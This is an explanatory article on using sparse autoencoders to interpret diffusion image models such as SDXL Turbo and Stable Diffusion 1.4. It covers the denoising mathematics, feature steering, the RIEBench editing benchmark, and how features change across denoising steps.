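# Sparse autoencoders for diffusion models and the timing of features during denoising

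## How diffusion models generate images and what a sparse autoencoder extracts from them

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. The same neural network runs at each step, on a slightly cleaner input each time. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 work this way, with a written prompt that determines what the picture shows. The computation between the prompt and the finished picture is much harder to read than either, because it consists of long lists of unlabeled numbers.

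A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on those internal numbers. It rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as fur, a face or a style of painting. The method became established in research on language models, where Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used it in *Towards Monosemanticity* to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied it to SDXL Turbo, a fast text-to-image model, in *One-Step is Enough*, which they describe as the first work of its kind on such models. A diffusion model runs its layers again at every step, so researchers can also study when a feature appears.

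### Adding and removing noise

Training runs in the opposite direction to generation: it spoils clean images with noise and teaches the network to estimate that noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version on which many later systems build. They fixed 1,000 noise levels and numbered them with a timestep t, from t = 1 (almost clean) to t = 1000 (almost pure noise). For a clean image x_0 and a random draw ε of standard Gaussian noise, the noisy image at timestep t is

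x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t lies between 0 and 1 and sets the mixture of image and noise. It is the product α_1 · α_2 · … · α_t, where α_t = 1 − β_t and β_t is a small constant that gives the variance of the noise added at level t. Ho and colleagues used a schedule in which β_t rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With this schedule, the image has a weight of about 0.95 and the noise a weight of about 0.32 at t = 100. At t = 500 the weights are about 0.28 and 0.96, and at t = 1000 the image's weight is below 0.01.

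Each training example combines a random image, a timestep drawn uniformly from the 1,000 and a fresh ε. The network ε_θ, where θ stands for its weights, receives x_t and t and outputs an estimate of ε. Training adjusts θ to reduce the squared error, averaged over images, timesteps and noise:

L(θ) = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² ]

The target is all the noise that has accumulated in x_t, a point that the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) makes explicitly, and not just the last increment. An estimate of the noise is therefore also an estimate of the clean image, because one can solve the mixing formula for x_0:

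x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

Some models predict the clean image directly, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats as mathematically equivalent.

To generate an image, the sampler draws x_1000 as pure noise and counts down. At each timestep it runs the network once and computes

x_{t−1} = (x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t + σ_t · ξ

The subtraction removes a little of the estimated noise, and the division restores the scale. The last term adds fresh noise ξ of a fixed size σ_t, except at the final update. Running a large network a thousand times is slow, so later samplers use only some of the timesteps. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025), for example, uses Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 50 steps. A denoising step is one update of the image by the sampler, while a timestep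 is the number given to the network to indicate the noise level. Timesteps count down as denoising proceeds, so early denoising steps have high timesteps and a noisy input, and late ones have low timesteps and a nearly clean input.

All denoising steps use the same network weights. Ho and colleagues gave the network the timestep as a vector of sine and cosine values, which lets the same layers compute different things at different noise levels.

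They also gave a rough account of the order in which image features appear. They displayed the running estimate x̂_0 during generation and saw large-scale features appear first and details last. They also froze x_t and completed it several times with different random noise. Completions from a high timestep shared only large-scale features, while completions from a low timestep agreed in everything but fine detail. Both tests rely on the network's output images, so they miss content that is present inside the network but not yet visible in its output. Tinaz and colleagues could predict the rough layout of a scene from the network's internal activity in the first step, when x̂_0 still shows nothing recognisable.

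### The denoising network

Large image models rarely run this process on pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the work behind Stable Diffusion, a separately trained autoencoder first compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers called the image latent. All noising and denoising happens on this latent, and a decoder turns the final denoised latent into pixels. The compressing autoencoder is unrelated to the sparse autoencoders that researchers use for interpretation. For these models, x_0 in the formulas above stands for the clean image latent.

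Denoising networks come in two main designs. A U-Net shrinks the grid in several stages down to a narrow middle part, the bottleneck, and then enlarges it again. Skip connections carry the representation at each stage of the shrinking half directly to the matching stage of the enlarging half, so fine spatial detail doesn't have to pass through the bottleneck. Interpreting the bottleneck alone therefore misses some of what the network has computed about the picture.

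The prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors. The cross-attention layer computes a query vector Q for each image position, and key vectors K and value vectors V from the text, and outputs

softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √m) · V

where m is the length of a query vector. The result is an average of the text's value vectors, weighted by how well each key matches the query. Each image position can in this way draw on the parts of the prompt that concern it, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes.

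The U-Net of SDXL Turbo contains 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention. Each block also has self-attention layers, which exchange information between image positions, and small feed-forward networks (MLPs), which process every position separately. A block adds an update to its input and passes on the sum. Surkov and colleagues worked with this update, the block's output minus its input, because it isolates the contribution of one block, whereas the output also includes the contributions of earlier blocks.

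A diffusion transformer does without the shrinking and enlarging. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) introduced this design. The first layer cuts the image latent into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. A uniform stack of transformer blocks then processes the tokens. In every block, adaptive layer normalisation computes scales and shifts from the timestep and applies the same ones to all tokens. The noise level therefore directly changes the vectors that researchers want to interpret.

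Most text-to-image generation also relies on classifier-free guidance, a way to make the picture follow the prompt more closely. The training procedure in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) drops the condition (here, the prompt) at random, so that one network learns to predict the noise both with and without it. At each denoising step the sampler runs the network on the prompt c and on an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference by a guidance scale w:

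ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t, t, c) + w · (ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅))

Guidance runs the model with and without the prompt, so every layer yields two vectors per position and step. Tinaz and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on the prompted and unprompted vectors, and concentrated on the prompted ones. Guidance also complicates steering, which means adding or removing a feature during generation to see what changes. Guidance amplifies the difference between the two predictions, so it does not amplify a change that shifts both equally. Surkov and colleagues found that adding a feature in both runs largely cancelled its effect, so they added it in the prompted run and subtracted it in the unprompted one.

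### Why single neurons are hard to read

An activation is the vector that a chosen layer produces at one image position and one denoising step. In the SDXL Turbo blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied, it has 1,280 entries. Individual entries are often hard to interpret because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. For example, the images on which entry 412 is large may have nothing obvious in common.

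The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them share neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in networks small enough to understand completely. One network was trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it stored more of them by giving up the right angles. The stored features then interfere with each other, so the presence of one looks like a weak presence of others. But rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, filters out much of the remaining interference. Interference is also easier to limit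 in high-dimensional spaces because, although only d directions can be exactly perpendicular in d dimensions, far more can be nearly perpendicular.

Researchers have not settled how far this carries over to large networks. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call superposition a hypothesis and note that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) add that researchers have mostly studied superposition with features that are sparse and uncorrelated. Visual features are often correlated. For example, an image that contains a beak usually contains feathers too. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons inside a language model's MLPs give as sparse a description as an SAE does.

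That last result matters less for block updates than it may seem. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the individual axes a special role. A block update, however, is added to the running sum between blocks. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation singles out the axes of a transformer's running sum, so one could rotate the whole coordinate system without changing the computation. There is therefore little reason to expect a single entry of such a vector to mean anything by itself, even without superposition.

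### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE looks for meaningful directions in place of meaningful neurons. It rests on the assumption that an activation h is approximately a weighted sum

h ≈ z_1 f_1 + z_2 f_2 + … + z_n f_n

in which most of the weights are zero. The directions f_1 to f_n form the dictionary, and the list of weights z is the code. A feature is one direction together with the number that gives its strength. It is a candidate for a concept until someone has tested it, and researchers dispute whether such features belong to the model at all.

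The encoder computes the code from the activation, and the decoder computes the reconstruction ĥ from the code:

z = S(W_enc (h − b) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b

The columns of the matrix W_dec are the directions f_1 to f_n. The vectors b and b_enc are learned offsets, and S is a rule that leaves only a few positive entries. Older dictionary methods search for the best code for each vector, which takes too long at this scale, so the encoder estimates the code in a single pass. One autoencoder can process all image positions in a layer. Each image supplied a 16 × 16 grid of activations, so Surkov and colleagues obtained 384 million training vectors per block from 1.5 million prompts.

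Training minimises the reconstruction loss ‖h − ĥ‖². A dictionary with more directions than h has entries can copy h perfectly without isolating individual features, so training also needs a constraint on the code, which has three common forms.

The oldest adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths times a constant λ:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (|z_1| + … + |z_n|)

The L1 penalty stands in for the number of nonzero entries, which changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, so implementations usually fix the directions at length one. The penalty also shrinks the strengths. Suppose h is exactly 3 times one unit-length direction and λ is 1. The loss (3 − z)² + z is smallest at z = 2.5, so the autoencoder understates the strength of a feature that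 it has identified correctly.

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero instead of using the penalty. This fixes the sparsity in advance and avoids the shrinkage. Its weakness is that it uses the same k for every activation, whether from a patch of plain sky or the middle of a crowd.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) loosens that rule by keeping the largest entries across a whole batch of activations. With a batch of 4,096 activations and k = 32, this keeps 131,072 entries. On language-model activations, some inputs had a single active feature and others more than 80, and reconstructions were better than with TopK at the same average sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues did not measure whether the features were easier to interpret. After training, they replace the batch rule with one fixed threshold, so an activation's code no longer depends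 on the rest of the batch. TopK and BatchTopK are both usually trained with an extra loss term to reduce dead features, which never become active and waste part of the dictionary.

Researchers commonly measure reconstruction quality by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that ĥ captures. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction. The fraction of variance unexplained is one minus the explained variance.

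### A small example

Take an activation with two entries, h = (2, 1), and a dictionary of four directions, each of length one:

f_1 = (1, 0), f_2 = (0, 1), f_3 = (0.8, 0.6), f_4 = (0.6, −0.8)

Let the encoder simply use the same four directions, with all offsets at zero. It multiplies h with each direction entry by entry and adds up the products:

| Direction | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
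| f_1 | 2 · 1 + 1 · 0 | 2.0 |
| f_2 | 2 · 0 + 1 · 1 | 1.0 |
| f_3 | 2 · 0.8 + 1 · 0.6 | 2.2 |
| f_4 | 2 · 0.6 − 1 · 0.8 | 0.4 |

With TopK and k = 1, only the largest result is kept, so the code is (0, 0, 2.2, 0). The reconstruction is 2.2 · (0.8, 0.6) = (1.76, 1.32). The error is (2, 1) − (1.76, 1.32) = (0.24, −0.32), and its squared length is 0.0576 + 0.1024 = 0.16. The squared length of h is 5, so reconstructing h from one of the four features leaves about 3 per cent of that squared length unexplained.

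Setting k = 2 makes this autoencoder worse. It would keep 2.2 for f_3 and 2.0 for f_1, and because these two directions largely overlap, the reconstruction would overshoot to (3.76, 1.32), with a squared error of 3.2. A real SAE therefore has to learn encoder weights and offsets that account for the overlap between its directions.

Several codes with two features reproduce h exactly, including (2, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2.2, 0.4) and (2/3, 0, 5/3, 0).

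In this field, a "feature basis" is the set of directions chosen to describe activations, in place of the neuron axes. For an SAE, it is the dictionary. In linear algebra, a basis of a d-dimensional space must have exactly d directions, none of them a combination of the others, so that every vector has exactly one expansion in it. The four directions above are not a basis in this stricter sense, because f_3 is 0.8 · f_1 + 0.6 · f_2, and neither is any dictionary with more directions than dimensions. Tinaz and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues therefore use the term "over-complete" basis.

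Because the exact code is not unique, the code an SAE assigns depends on the sparsity rule as well as on the activation. All three exact codes use two features, so a limit of two features does not favour any of them. An L1 penalty would favour the third, whose strengths add up to 2.33, compared with 3 for the first and 2.6 for the second.

### What time adds

In a diffusion model, the distribution of a layer's activations changes from one denoising step to the next. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo et al., 2025) reports this for PixArt, a diffusion transformer. The change is unsurprising, since the input at high timesteps is mostly noise.

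In the small example, suppose that at some later step every activation in the layer includes the same offset of (−1.5, 1), unrelated to the picture's content. The content that used to give (2, 1) now gives (0.5, 2). The four results become 0.5, 2.0, 1.6 and −1.3, and the code changes from (0, 0, 2.2, 0) to (0, 2, 0, 0). Someone who read only the codes would wrongly report that the third feature had vanished and that the second had first appeared at this step. An autoencoder that subtracted the right offset for this step would return the old code. In a real network, though, part of the shift may be new content that the model has just added to the picture, and nothing in the activations labels which part is which.

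Training an SAE on a diffusion model therefore requires choosing which denoising steps to train on. One option is to train on a single step, as Surkov and colleagues did, and then check whether the dictionary still works at others. Another is to train a separate autoencoder for each step, as Tinaz and colleagues did at three points in the process. This suits each step's distribution, but a feature in one dictionary has no fixed counterpart in the next. Pooling activations from all steps into one training set makes features comparable over time, but a single dictionary must then cover every noise level. Huang and colleagues condition a shared dictionary on the timestep, which the autoencoder receives as an extra input and adjusts for with a learned scale and shift. It is also possible to decompose the whole trajectory, which is the sequence of activations at one layer and image position over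 all denoising steps.

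## A dictionary trained on one denoising step: SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo can generate an image in a single denoising step, so researchers can use it to study a diffusion model without having to account for changes between steps. It is a distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), trained to produce in one to four steps a result that takes the original many more. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) gives 50 steps as a typical figure for earlier Stable Diffusion models.

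With one step, all activations in a layer come from the same noise level, so the autoencoder doesn't have to account for changes between steps. The input is pure noise, and a single pass through the network determines the layout, objects and colours. By default SDXL Turbo also runs without classifier-free guidance, so each layer produces only one vector per image position.

Surkov and colleagues first posted their study of this one-step case in October 2024. An updated version, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, added the result behind the title *One-Step is Enough*. According to their project page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, the dictionaries also work on models that take several steps.

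### Four blocks and their dictionaries

To find the most influential of the 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention, Surkov and colleagues removed each block's update in turn and compared the resulting image with the original. They used LPIPS, which uses a vision network to estimate how different two images look to a person, with 0 meaning identical. Over 20 prompts, four blocks scored between 0.35 and 0.52: down.2.1 in the shrinking half of the U-Net, mid.0 in the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 in the enlarging half. The other seven scored between 0.16 and 0.28. Several convolutional blocks, which have no attention layers, scored as high as the top four or higher, up to 0.85, so the four dictionaries leave out some of the most influential parts of the network.

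Each autoencoder takes the updates of one block as input, so a feature in its dictionary describes something that block added. Differences between the dictionaries reflect differences between the blocks.

The 1.5 million training prompts were captions from the LAION-COCO dataset. The main dictionaries have 5,120 features, four times the 1,280 entries of an update, and use TopK with values of k from 5 to 160. Surkov and colleagues found no dead features. To test the autoencoders, they generated pictures from 100 captions with one block's update replaced by its reconstruction. The table compares the results for k = 20 with the effect of removing the block.

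| Block | Explained variance | LPIPS with reconstructed update | LPIPS with update removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 78.8% | 0.219 | 0.512 |
| mid.0 | 66.5% | 0.133 | 0.345 |
| up.0.0 | 70.6% | 0.130 | 0.395 |
| up.0.1 | 74.2% | 0.110 | 0.521 |

The last two columns come from different sets of prompts, so they allow only a rough comparison. Still, explained variance is clearly a poor guide to visible damage, because the autoencoder for down.2.1 explains the most variance, yet its errors change the picture most. Sparser codes explain less variance, between 58.8 and 73.7 per cent with k = 10. Shrinking the dictionary to 640 features at the same k lowers this to between 51.5 and 62.8 per cent.

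Most of the published example images come from dictionaries with k = 10, while the editing benchmark and the reconstruction tests at later steps use k = 160. Some of the evidence that the features are easy to name therefore comes from different dictionaries than the evidence that they transfer to later steps.

### How the blocks differ

For steering, Surkov and colleagues leave the original update u in place and add a feature's direction to it:

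u′ = u + a · f_j

Replacing u with an edited reconstruction would mix the feature's effect with the reconstruction error. The strength a can differ between image positions, so a user can paint a feature onto part of a picture. In one variant, a is a multiple of the feature's existing strength, which amplifies or weakens the feature where it is already active. In another, the model runs on an empty prompt and a single feature replaces the block's whole update.

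Features of down.2.1 tend to concern objects and the overall scene. For a prompt about a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue, suppressing individual features removed the strings of lights or the tents, or altered the sloth's face. Down.2.1 features often produced recognisable objects when switched on alone with an empty prompt, while up.0.1 features produced texture-like images. Features of up.0.0 respond to small parts such as collars, suit buttons or an animal's lower jaw, and seem to have an effect only in a suitable context. Features of mid.0 are the hardest to characterise. Some respond to a location, such as the border of the image, and steering with them changes little.

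These descriptions come from inspecting examples, so Surkov and colleagues also looked for numerical evidence. For each feature, they drew 10 images from the top 5 per cent of those that activate it and averaged the similarity of all pairs, measured with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. They also used CLIP to compare the empty-prompt images with the word "texture", and measured how far the pixels in a feature's active region deviate from their average colour.

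| Block | Image similarity, SAE features | Image similarity, neurons | Similarity to "texture" | Colour deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 86.2 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 84.7 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 86.3 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 73.8 |
| Random images | 0.57 | – | 0.13 | 90.7 |

Images from the same prompt have a similarity of 0.89. In every block, the features are more specific than neurons, but in mid.0 the gap is only 0.03, and individual features vary by about 0.10 around each average. The colour column supports the view that up.0.1 is a block for colour and style. Real photographs of textures score 0.18 in the texture column, lower than the empty-prompt images from up.0.1.

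Surkov and colleagues also tested how local the effects are by amplifying features and comparing the change in pixel values inside and outside the active region. At one strength, the two averages were 98.9 and 34.7 for up.0.1, and 128.9 and 105.6 for down.2.1. They conclude that up.0.1 acts mainly where its features are active and that down.2.1 affects the whole picture. Their table's caption lists the larger numbers as the outside averages, which would reverse the conclusion, but this is probably a mistake because the example images show local changes.

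For down.2.1, Surkov and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a vision-language model, write a caption for each feature from images that activate it. The captions had a CLIP similarity of 0.21 to strongly activating images and 0.12 to random ones. Their similarity to images produced by switching on the feature with an empty prompt was 0.19, although GPT-4o had not been given those images. This is good evidence that the features cause what they appear to represent. The features are less reliable as detectors. When the researchers generated images from the 100 prompts closest to a caption, the feature was active somewhere in 60 per cent of the images on average, compared with 6 per cent for the random baseline. Some captions may be imprecise, but an inactive feature is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

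Based on these results, they tentatively hypothesize that down.2.1 determines the composition, mid.0 adds abstract information, up.0.0 adds details, and up.0.1 fills in colour, texture and style. Earlier work on ordinary diffusion models found a similar order across denoising steps, with layout first and material and style last. In SDXL Turbo's single step, that order appears across the layers.

### RIEBench

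RIEBench (representation-based image editing benchmark) tests whether features can carry a specific visual property from one generation to another. Surkov and colleagues built it from PIEBench, an existing set of paired prompts for image editing. They examined the first 50 examples in each of nine edit categories, which range from changing an object to changing the style, and discarded those in which the models had not drawn or located the relevant content properly. This left 296 examples.

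Each example begins with two runs from the same random noise. In one case the original prompt is "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the edit prompt replaces the bunny with a pig. A segmentation model, Grounded SAM2, marks the animal in each picture. The feature strengths are then averaged over the marked positions and over the denoising steps, and every feature j receives a score:

score_j = s_j / (s_1 + … + s_n) − t_j / (t_1 + … + t_n)

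Here s_j is the feature's average strength in the pig and t_j is its average strength in the bunny. Features with high scores are typical of the pig, and features with low scores are typical of the bunny. A third run uses the original prompt, adds the highest-scoring features at the strengths they had in the pig, and subtracts the lowest-scoring features at the strengths they had in the bunny. The size of the change can differ between denoising steps, but within each step it is the same at every position in the marked area.

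In this benchmark, a good edit has a small LPIPS distance from the original picture and a large increase in CLIP similarity to the edit prompt. The results form a curve for each method and number of features, with no single overall score. Surkov and colleagues compared the SAE features with two baselines. One transfers neurons from the MLPs inside the same blocks, and the other transfers the whole average block update, which requires no dictionary.

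In most categories the methods did about equally well, gaining similar amounts of CLIP similarity for a given LPIPS distance. Neurons did better at changing objects when large changes to the picture were acceptable. SAE features and whole updates did clearly better than neurons at changing content, colour, material and style. No method could change a pose, which is unsurprising because adding one constant vector across an area cannot easily rearrange its parts. Deletion often failed in a different way. In one example, a laptop that the edit should have removed reappeared elsewhere.

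The SAE's advantage is that an edit requires few units. Surkov and colleagues transferred between 40 and 640 of the 20,480 features in the four dictionaries, compared with between 12,800 and all 204,800 of the neurons. But the whole-update baseline did as well without a dictionary, and the SAE edit approaches that baseline as the number of transferred features grows. The RIEBench results therefore support the SAE more as a way to see and select the parts of an edit than as a better editing method.

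Most of the useful features in the ranking came from up.0.1 for changes of colour, material, background and style, and from up.0.0 for the other categories. Few came from mid.0 or down.2.1, although down.2.1 had a strong effect in the steering examples. The two runs in a pair share their noise and most of their prompt, so they may differ little in composition, which would leave few down.2.1 features to transfer.

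Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) later reused the prompt pairs in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*. For 290 pairs, they switched between the two prompts during generation to test whether a code reveals when the switch happened.

### From one step to many

RIEBench already involves some transfer over time, because its SDXL Turbo runs use four denoising steps and the dictionaries were trained on one. Surkov and colleagues also tested this reuse directly, on four-step SDXL Turbo and on the SDXL base model. The first test changes only the number of steps. The second also changes the model, but *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) notes that distillation left the architecture unchanged, so the two models differ only in their weights. Their blocks therefore correspond one to one, and the updates from matching blocks have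 the same number of entries.

The reconstruction test used 100 generated images per model and the dictionaries with k = 160. At each denoising step, Surkov and colleagues computed how much of the variance in the updates the one-step dictionaries explained. They report that this share remained high throughout both the four-step process and the base model's 20-step process, but they plot the results without giving numbers. They did not train dictionaries on the later steps for comparison, so the test does not show how much accuracy is lost by reusing the one-step dictionaries. Lei and Yao (2026) report in *SharedSAE* that one-step dictionaries left 0.492 of the variance unexplained, against 0.400 for a dictionary trained on all 50 steps of SDXL, but they ran the one-step dictionaries at only one step, so their comparison does not measure this loss either.

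A second test compared the codes at neighbouring denoising steps by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two codes have the same proportions and 0 when they have no active features in common. The similarity rose quickly in the first steps and then stayed high for most of the process. But small changes can add up. If a code turned 10 degrees in the same direction at each step, neighbouring codes would have a similarity of 0.98, but the first and tenth would share no active features. Lei and Yao instead compared each step with the start of generation. In down.2.1, the overlap between a concept's five strongest features and those at the start fell from 0.746 to 0.485.

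These results are compatible if the feature directions are fairly stable, because a dictionary can then stay accurate even as different features become active. But high explained variance with k = 160 is only moderate evidence for stable directions, since 160 features together can approximate many vectors for which the dictionary has no dedicated feature. The transfer results are also consistent with a finding by Yeung and colleagues that, in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, activations after roughly the first 10 to 15 of 50 steps differ mainly in scale. A vector that changes only in scale keeps its direction, so one dictionary should describe the activations about equally well across those later steps.

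Steering gives more direct evidence about individual features. Surkov and colleagues added the same direction in one-step SDXL Turbo, four-step SDXL Turbo and 25-step SDXL base, and saw similar changes. For example, feature 2301 of down.2.1 made the subject look more evil in all three. They report selected examples and give no success rate across the dictionary.

On SDXL base they also varied when they steered, either starting late and continuing to the end or steering during only five of the 25 steps. Steering through the whole run changed the picture most, and later starts preserved more of the original. Later starts also mean fewer steered steps, so the five-step windows are the fairer comparison. In those windows, up.0.1 features such as a tiger texture seemed to begin working later than down.2.1 features, so different blocks may be effective at different times. This agrees with the division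 between composition and style, although it rests on a few features and two pictures, a pirate and a cat.

The approach also worked on FLUX.1 schnell, a diffusion transformer. Surkov and colleagues trained a dictionary of 12,288 features on its layer 18, again using one denoising step. With these features they could steer both schnell's four-step generation and 25-step generation in the related FLUX.1 dev. Steering worked best when they added each feature at every layer from 18 onwards. Other groups have since trained autoencoders on FLUX.1.

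### Features missing from a one-step dictionary

At an intermediate denoising step, the network receives a partly formed picture and has to separate existing content from the remaining noise and determine what to change. Some directions may serve only this purpose. In one-step generation the input is pure noise, so a dictionary trained on the resulting activations would have had no training signal for those directions.

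The tests above could easily miss such a gap. If a missing direction accounts for 1 per cent of the variance at some step, explained variance falls by only about one percentage point. The encoder still selects the strongest features in the dictionary, so the missing content appears as a mixture of other features or stays in the reconstruction error. Steering cannot detect the gap either, because it only tests directions already in the dictionary.

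A stricter test would be to train a second dictionary on intermediate steps and look for features with no counterpart in the first. Surkov and colleagues did not do this. Their dictionaries can show when a known feature becomes active in a multi-step model, but they cannot show that a step introduces no new features.

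## A separate dictionary for each denoising step: Stable Diffusion 1.4

A dictionary can include features that arise only at intermediate steps if it is trained on data from those steps. Tinaz and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) therefore trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and final steps of a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion v1.4. They used the features to predict where objects would appear in the finished image, then edited features at different stages to see when layout and style could still change.

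### Training at three steps

Tinaz and colleagues generated the training data from 200,000 LAION-COCO prompts, using a guidance scale of 7.5. They sampled with DDIM, a common sampler that adds no fresh noise between steps, so the starting noise and the prompt fully determine the picture.

As in the SDXL Turbo study, the autoencoders take block updates as input. The updates come from the bottleneck block (mid) and the nearest block with cross-attention on each side of it, one in the shrinking half (down) and one in the enlarging half (up). The mid block has an 8 × 8 grid of image positions, and the other two have 16 × 16 grids. Each dictionary has 5,120 features.

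The activations come from three blocks at three steps in two runs, one with the prompt and one without, which makes 18 sets. Tinaz and colleagues trained two autoencoders on each set, one with k = 10 and one with k = 20. Each took an hour or less to train on a single GPU. An extra loss term trains the 256 features that have been inactive longest to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. The table gives the explained variance for the prompted run with k = 20.

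| Block | First step | Middle step | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 60.5% | 45.1% | 44.8% |
| Mid | 63.3% | 57.0% | 57.3% |
| Up | 65.3% | 52.9% | 52.5% |

These values are lower than those of the SDXL Turbo dictionaries with the same size and sparsity. At the middle and final steps, the down dictionary explains less than half of the variance. The first step is the easiest to reconstruct, especially in the unprompted run, where explained variance reaches 77.7 per cent in the up block. This is probably because every picture in that run has the same empty prompt, so only the noise differs at the first step.

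### Labelling features without a language model

Unlike Surkov and colleagues, who used GPT-4o, Tinaz and colleagues avoided language models because they can hallucinate objects, miscount them and react to the wording of the instructions, and because captioning large numbers of images is expensive. Their procedure has five steps:

1. They generated pictures from 40,000 new prompts and recorded the strength of every feature at every image position.
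2. Three vision models annotated the finished pictures. RAM listed the objects, Grounding DINO located them, and SAM traced the exact area of each one, called its mask.
3. For each feature and picture, they rescaled the strengths to run from 0 to 1 and counted the feature as active wherever the result exceeded 0.1.
4. They compared this active region with each mask. If the overlap exceeded 0.5, they added the object's name to the feature's list of labels.
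5. They turned the names into vectors with Word2Vec, which gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, and averaged them into one vector per feature.

Overlap means intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose a dog covers 40 positions and a feature is active at 30, of which 25 lie on the dog. The overlap is 25 / (40 + 30 − 25) = 0.56, so the feature is labelled "dog". A feature that is active only on the dog's head, at 12 positions, has an overlap of 12 / 40 = 0.3 and gets no label, unless the vision models also marked the head separately. The method is therefore more likely to label features for whole objects than features for parts.

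One feature's labels included "field", "pasture", "lawn" and "golf course", which a person would easily summarise as "grass". Several features often cover the same region, and Tinaz and colleagues suggest that they describe different aspects of it, such as "food" and "round". Other features are active across the whole picture and seem to represent its style or setting.

A few features respond to a fixed place, such as a corner or an edge, whatever the picture shows. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that TopK causes this, because it selects k features at every position. When fewer than k meaningful features are available, the autoencoder fills the remaining slots with directions that only reduce the error. But Surkov and colleagues also found features for the image border in SDXL Turbo's bottleneck, and a network that lays out a picture may well need to represent position.

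Each feature's labels become more consistent during denoising. Tinaz and colleagues measured how close a feature's labels are to their average vector, and this score rose from 0.588 at the first step to 0.639 at the middle and 0.664 at the end. Features also became more distinct, as the average similarity between them fell from 0.433 to 0.344. Both changes are small compared with the variation between features, which has a standard deviation of about 0.17. They may also partly reflect the labelling method, which compares active regions at every step with masks from the finished picture. The regions match those masks less exactly at the first step, so a feature is more likely to get a wrong label.

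### Predicting the layout from the first step

To predict a layout, Tinaz and colleagues take the strongest features at each image position and look up their word vectors. They then compare each position with the vector of a noun from the prompt, such as "church". The positions where the similarity exceeds a threshold form the predicted mask for that noun.

They tested this on 5,000 further prompts, leaving out nouns that Word2Vec did not contain or that the vision models did not find in the finished picture. At the first step, the masks predicted from the mid block's features had an average overlap of about 0.26 with the reference masks. The overlap rose in later steps and levelled off by the middle of the run, partly because of errors in the reference masks, which were often less accurate than the predictions at the final step. The predictions also became more specific. In one picture,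 the mask for "church" covered the whole building at the middle step but left out the doors and windows at the final step, presumably because more specific features had replaced the general one there.

Tinaz and colleagues give no chance baseline for the 0.26, and chance could account for a good part of it. If an object covers a quarter of the picture and the prediction marks a random quarter, the expected overlap is about 0.14. Marking the whole picture would score 0.25. Objects also tend to appear near the centre, which raises the score of any method that has learned this. A better baseline would score each prediction against the mask of the same noun in a different picture.

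Other research makes it more plausible that the first step contains real information about layout. In *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained an object detector on the starting noise alone. They generated pictures from 20,000 noises and labelled each noise with the places where objects later appeared. For sports balls, the detector scored 0.325 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 0.201 after they shuffled the labels between noises. With shuffled labels, a detector can learn only common positions, so the higher score shows that the noise itself helps determine where an object goes. A detector that also had to name the object scored only 0.091, so the noise influences an object's place much more than its kind.

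The starting noise can even work against the prompt. When the prompt placed an object on the right but the noise made the left more likely, Ban and colleagues found the object on the right in 35.0 per cent of pictures and on the left in 32.5 per cent. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, found a similar effect on the number of objects. Their prompts specified between 30 and 50 objects, but each starting noise tended to produce a particular number, and half of all pictures clustered around these numbers.

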